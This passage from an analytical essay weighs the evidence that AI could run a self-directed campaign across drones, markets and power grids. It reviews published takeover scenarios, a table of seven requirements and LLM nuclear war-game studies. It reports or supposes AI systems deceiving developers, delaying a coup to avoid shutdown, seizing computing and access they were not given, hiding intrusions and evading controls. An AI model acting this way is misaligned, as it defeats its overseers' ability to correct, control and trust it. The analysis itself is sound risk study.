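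The incidents show even less about whether AI can run drone fleets. The agents coordinated through written messages, and some waited minutes or hours for a reply. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers more than 7 kilometres in six minutes. Drones in a swarm have to decide within seconds which drone attacks which target, while they are moving and someone may be jamming their radios.

Russell told his audience that similar events "could easily occur in financial markets". This is plausible because agents that collect exposed passwords might find one for a trading account. So far the claim is only "argued". The nearest case is the wallet of worthless test coins, and spending them did not affect any prices.

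## What a self-directed campaign across all three domains would need

An AI that used drones, markets and power grids together for its own ends would be taking strategic action, meaning that it would pursue a self-chosen goal over a long period and adapt to opponents without human direction. There is no public record of an AI system doing this in even one of the three domains. The argument that one could is based on written scenarios, which vary a good deal in how much evidence supports each step.

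### The published scenarios

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works for *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Only 12 were detailed enough for the researchers to estimate what the outcome would cost. Four of these end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics, two in the disruption of critical infrastructure, and one each in war, a cyberattack, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. Extinction may be overrepresented because, as the researchers point out, its cost is unusually easy to calculate.

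The cheapest of the 12 outcomes would cost $30 billion, about three times as much as NotPetya. Nothing comparable had happened by the time of the review, and Stix and colleagues don't estimate how likely any of the scenarios is.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes how a campaign could begin when someone releases a capable agent without safeguards and tells it to "survive and spread". The agent steals cryptocurrency, copies itself to scattered data centres and uses hacked cameras and private messages for blackmail. It then takes over humanoid robots and uses them to release biological weapons. The cryptocurrency theft has some support, because North Korea has stolen billions this way, although with human hackers. The robots existed only as early prototypes when the paper came out in 2025. ChaosGPT, an early agent that someone told to cause harm, achieved nothing. A person also supplies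 the goal in the paper's scenario, so even if every step happened, the independence grade would be "chooses the means to a given goal".

The same paper describes a slower route that involves no attack, in which companies and armies hand decisions to AI because their competitors do, until switching it off would be too damaging. There is evidence for the first stage. Jamming has already pushed Ukrainian units to let software steer drones through the last stretch of flight. Only argument supports the later stages, in which people forget how to do the work themselves and can no longer take it back.

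AI 2027, a 2025 forecast in story form by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, gives the most detailed chain of events. A committee votes 6–4 to keep using an AI that seems to be deceiving its developers. The AI designs a successor, which gains officials' trust by giving excellent advice. The successor convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while a Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both governments set up AI-run industrial zones, which produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and uses drones to hunt down the survivors.

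In the story, people give this AI money, factories and access to the military, so it doesn't have to break into a power grid or manipulate a market. It could plausibly attempt a coup in 2027, but it waits because people might still shut it down.

*AI 2027* supports its dates for automated AI research with separate forecasts. For the growth in robots, it points out that a car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, and that countries converted whole industries to weapons production in the Second World War. It has much less evidence for the AI's goals and strategy, and describes the late stages as guesswork, like predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It also assumes that the AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* treats this as a possibility, and *AI 2027* has a second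 ending, starting from the same committee vote, in which people stay in control.

### Seven requirements

All three routes depend on some mix of the same seven things. The table gives the closest case so far for each of the seven, with a grade that applies only to that case.

| Requirement | Closest case | Evidence grade | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting goal | Agents worked for days to pass a test at OpenAI | Confirmed, for a goal people gave | A goal the AI chose and kept for months |
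| Money | Six models traded $10,000 each, which a company had given them | Used | Earning or stealing enough to pay its own way |
| Computing power | Agents gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | Used | Keeping it after the owner finds out |
| Weapons and control systems | An agent finished a practice attack that included industrial systems | Simulated | Command of real armed drones or a real grid |
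| Physical upkeep | None | Argued | Machines that arm, charge and repair other machines |
| Secrecy | Two of three victims failed to notice break-ins by Anthropic's models | Used | Hiding on purpose for a long time |
| Adapting to defenders | OpenAI's agents found other ways in when controls blocked them | Used | Doing so for months against people who are fighting back |

The whole campaign takes the grade of its weakest part, which is "argued".

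The goal is the hardest requirement to find evidence for. In Stuart Russell's well-known example, a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee, although nobody told it to protect itself. Reinforcement learning has produced similar intermediate goals. In an OpenAI experiment with simulated hide-and-seek, programs rewarded only for staying hidden learned to build shelters. But in both cases the intermediate goal still serves the one people assigned. A self-chosen goal would need a further step, in which training rewards some means so often that the system starts to pursue it for its own sake, as some people come to want money they have no plans to spend. This could happen in AI systems, but the agents that acted beyond their instructions in 2026 provide at most a hint of it.

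Computing power is harder to keep than to seize. A large AI model runs on racks of expensive chips that use a lot of electricity, and someone has to pay for both. An agent can hide for a while in a data centre that others are using, but the more copies it runs, the more it slows the owner's work and the sooner someone investigates.

Upkeep matters more the longer a campaign lasts. An AI that seized a loaded drone launcher would still need people to reload it. It might hire workers who think they work for an ordinary company. The closest evidence suggests this deception could fail. In AISI's test, an agent invented people to promote code to a software maintainer, who rejected it.

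### Language models in war games

The best evidence on adapting to an opponent comes from games in which language models play national leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played 21 nuclear crises against one another and against copies of themselves. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced one side's move with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew about the replacement.

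The table shows how often each model reached each level, as a share of the games it played.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases. Each model played 14 times, counting the game against its own copy twice, so 14 percent is two cases and 7 percent is one. GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme both times, and the accident rule raised it to all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

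The finding that the models did not make concessions is more robust. Eight of the options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

GPT-5.2 also behaved differently under deadlines, using tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with a deadline and 17 percent of its games without one. In one game it spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, then launched a large nuclear attack on the 19th. Only some scenarios had deadlines, and Payne acknowledges that other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

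*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with single questions instead of a long game. It varied the country and the wording in 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent (ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu) to 23 percent (GLM, from another Chinese developer). Random choice would have produced 40 percent, because two of the five options were nuclear. No model chose nuclear use itself in more than 1.9 percent of answers.

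These rates look far lower than Payne's, partly because the two studies count differently. Payne's figures are the share of games in which a model used nuclear weapons at least once, and his games averaged about 16 turns. A model with a 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use on each turn would use them at least once in 26 percent of such games (1 − 0.981^16), which is still far below Payne's figures. Competition may explain the rest of the gap, since Payne's models faced an opponent who was also escalating, and they could lose the game by holding back.

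The answers also varied between attempts. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The researchers also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A system with a firm aim of its own should give steadier answers. But the models had no memory of earlier answers, so the result is weaker evidence about an agent that keeps notes on a plan.

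Play in a text game is weak evidence of real strategic action. The game gives the model a list of options, reports the state of the world accurately and carries out whatever the model picks. The model can order a "limited strike" in one line of text, without having to fuel aircraft or rely on officers who might refuse. The researcher also supplies the goal and part of the personality. Payne's briefing described one leader as "unpredictable", which probably explains some of the models' talk about using unpredictability as a weapon. The grade for outmanoeuvring an opponent is therefore "simulated", and the grade for independence is "chooses the means to a given goal". The studies are more useful as a warning to governments that ask language models for advice, because a model that never suggests a concession is a bad adviser in a crisis.

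### Whether an AI would get the access

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they can make much use of it. They expect it to spread slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish capability from power. A very capable system has little effect on the world if nobody connects it to anything important. A company would normally try it on smaller jobs before letting it run something critical, and a system that followed its instructions in a disastrously literal way would fail at those jobs first.

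The Hugging Face attack partly supports this argument. It came from models under test, and OpenAI then deactivated the main one, which is roughly how trying a system on smaller jobs should work. But the agents took access that OpenAI had not given them, so access doesn't depend only on what people decide to grant.

GPT-5.2's behaviour in the war games is evidence against the idea that smaller jobs reveal how a system will act later. Anyone who had watched it only in games without a deadline would have called it cautious, perhaps too cautious. A deadline was enough to change its behaviour, so it could mislead such an observer without any secret plan. The problem is worse in AI 2027, where the AI behaves well because it knows its developers are testing it.

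Stix and colleagues expect AI's access to widen as it improves and as economic and military competition pushes people to use it in more critical places, with more tools and fewer restrictions. Society could then reach what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, everything it needs to cause a disaster except a trigger. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. They think society would be highly unlikely to avoid a serious loss of control forever.

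The two sides disagree mostly about pace. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that hospitals and power companies will move slowly, because they have regulators, old equipment and little to gain from hurrying. Armies at war move faster, as Ukraine's quick adoption of terminal guidance showed. If access widens quickly anywhere, it will most likely be where people fear losing to a rival.

### Why estimates can differ so widely

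Suppose a campaign has five requirements, and there is a 50 percent chance that an AI will be able to meet each one by some date. If the five are independent, the chance that it can meet them all is 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. If a single cause would let it meet all five, the chance is 50 percent. Two people who agree on the chance for each requirement can therefore differ by a factor of 16 on the chance for all five, because they disagree about how the requirements are related.

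Cases in between follow the common cause closely. Say there is a 25 percent chance of a breakthrough that supplies all five, and without it each has a one-in-three chance on its own. Each requirement still has a 50 percent chance overall:

0.25 + 0.75 × ⅓ = 0.5

The chance of having all five is

0.25 + 0.75 × (⅓)^5 ≈ 0.253

Almost all of that 25 percent comes from the breakthrough. Estimating the five requirements separately is of little use to someone who thinks such a breakthrough is plausible.

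Meeting one requirement can also make another harder to meet. Every theft, purchase and hired worker gives somebody a chance to notice the campaign. If meeting the other four requirements cut the chance of staying secret from 50 to 10 percent, the chance of meeting all five would fall to 0.5^4 × 0.1, or about 0.6 percent.

All these numbers are invented, but much of the dispute is about which calculation is closer to the truth. In AI 2027 and *Superintelligence Strategy*, an AI that far exceeds people at everything meets nearly all the requirements together, because it can steal money, persuade officials, design robots and hide what it is doing. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, a different institution controls each requirement, so a bank, a utility and an army would all have to fail, despite having different staff, rules and equipment.

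These requirements are probably only partly independent. Better hacking skills would help an AI get money and computing power, stay hidden and adapt to defenders, so the probabilities of meeting those four requirements shouldn't be multiplied as if they were independent. Weapons and upkeep depend much more on what people have built and whom they let control it, and hacking skills can't replace a cracked propeller. Persuasion could connect the two groups, since an AI that could reliably persuade people to help wouldn't need robots for physical work.

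This also explains why Stix and colleagues recommend giving each AI system only the tools and permissions that its task requires. These limits keep success in one place from giving access to all the others, though they don't make a system less capable. An army that used one AI system to fly its drones, guard its networks and order its spare parts would create the common cause itself, because the same system would have access to all three.

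### A state that directs the AI

A government that wanted to use AI in all three domains would supply the goal itself, so the AI would not need one of its own. The government already has money, weapons, repair crews and people who can keep a secret. In the example with five requirements, a state that already met three would need only the other two, and its chance of having all five would be 25 percent instead of 3 percent. That percentage measures only ability, and a state that could run such a campaign might still hold back for fear of retaliation.

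The operation wouldn't need one AI in charge, either. Drone units, hackers and people spreading false news can work from the same timetable, as artillery and infantry have long done. Russia has come closest, with the 2022 grid hack that coincided with a missile attack and its later V2U drones. There is no sign that AI played a part in the hack, and no public case of a state using AI to manipulate a major market. Using AI for some part of the work in each domain is therefore much better supported than a joint campaign, which is still "argued". But a campaign run by a state has far fewer untested steps than one in which an AI acts for itself.

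*Superintelligence Strategy* warns that a state might use AI to build a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a rival's critical infrastructure. The paper doesn't show how this would work, and even the week-long American blackout that GovAI studied is far beyond anything attackers have done. A terrorist group would find a campaign across all three domains harder still. AI can supply some of the skills the group lacks, but its members would still have to buy, store and arm the drones without anyone reporting them. The group could more easily do limited harm in one domain.

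Automation could also carry a war between states further than either government intended. Suppose both let software retaliate without waiting for a person. If one system misclassified a fault as an attack and fired, the other side's system would respond to a real attack, possibly before anyone had worked out what went wrong. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. Fixed-rule automation would be enough to remove someone like Petrov from the process, so the scenario doesn't require a clever or hostile AI. It is graded "argued" because no war is known to have started this way.
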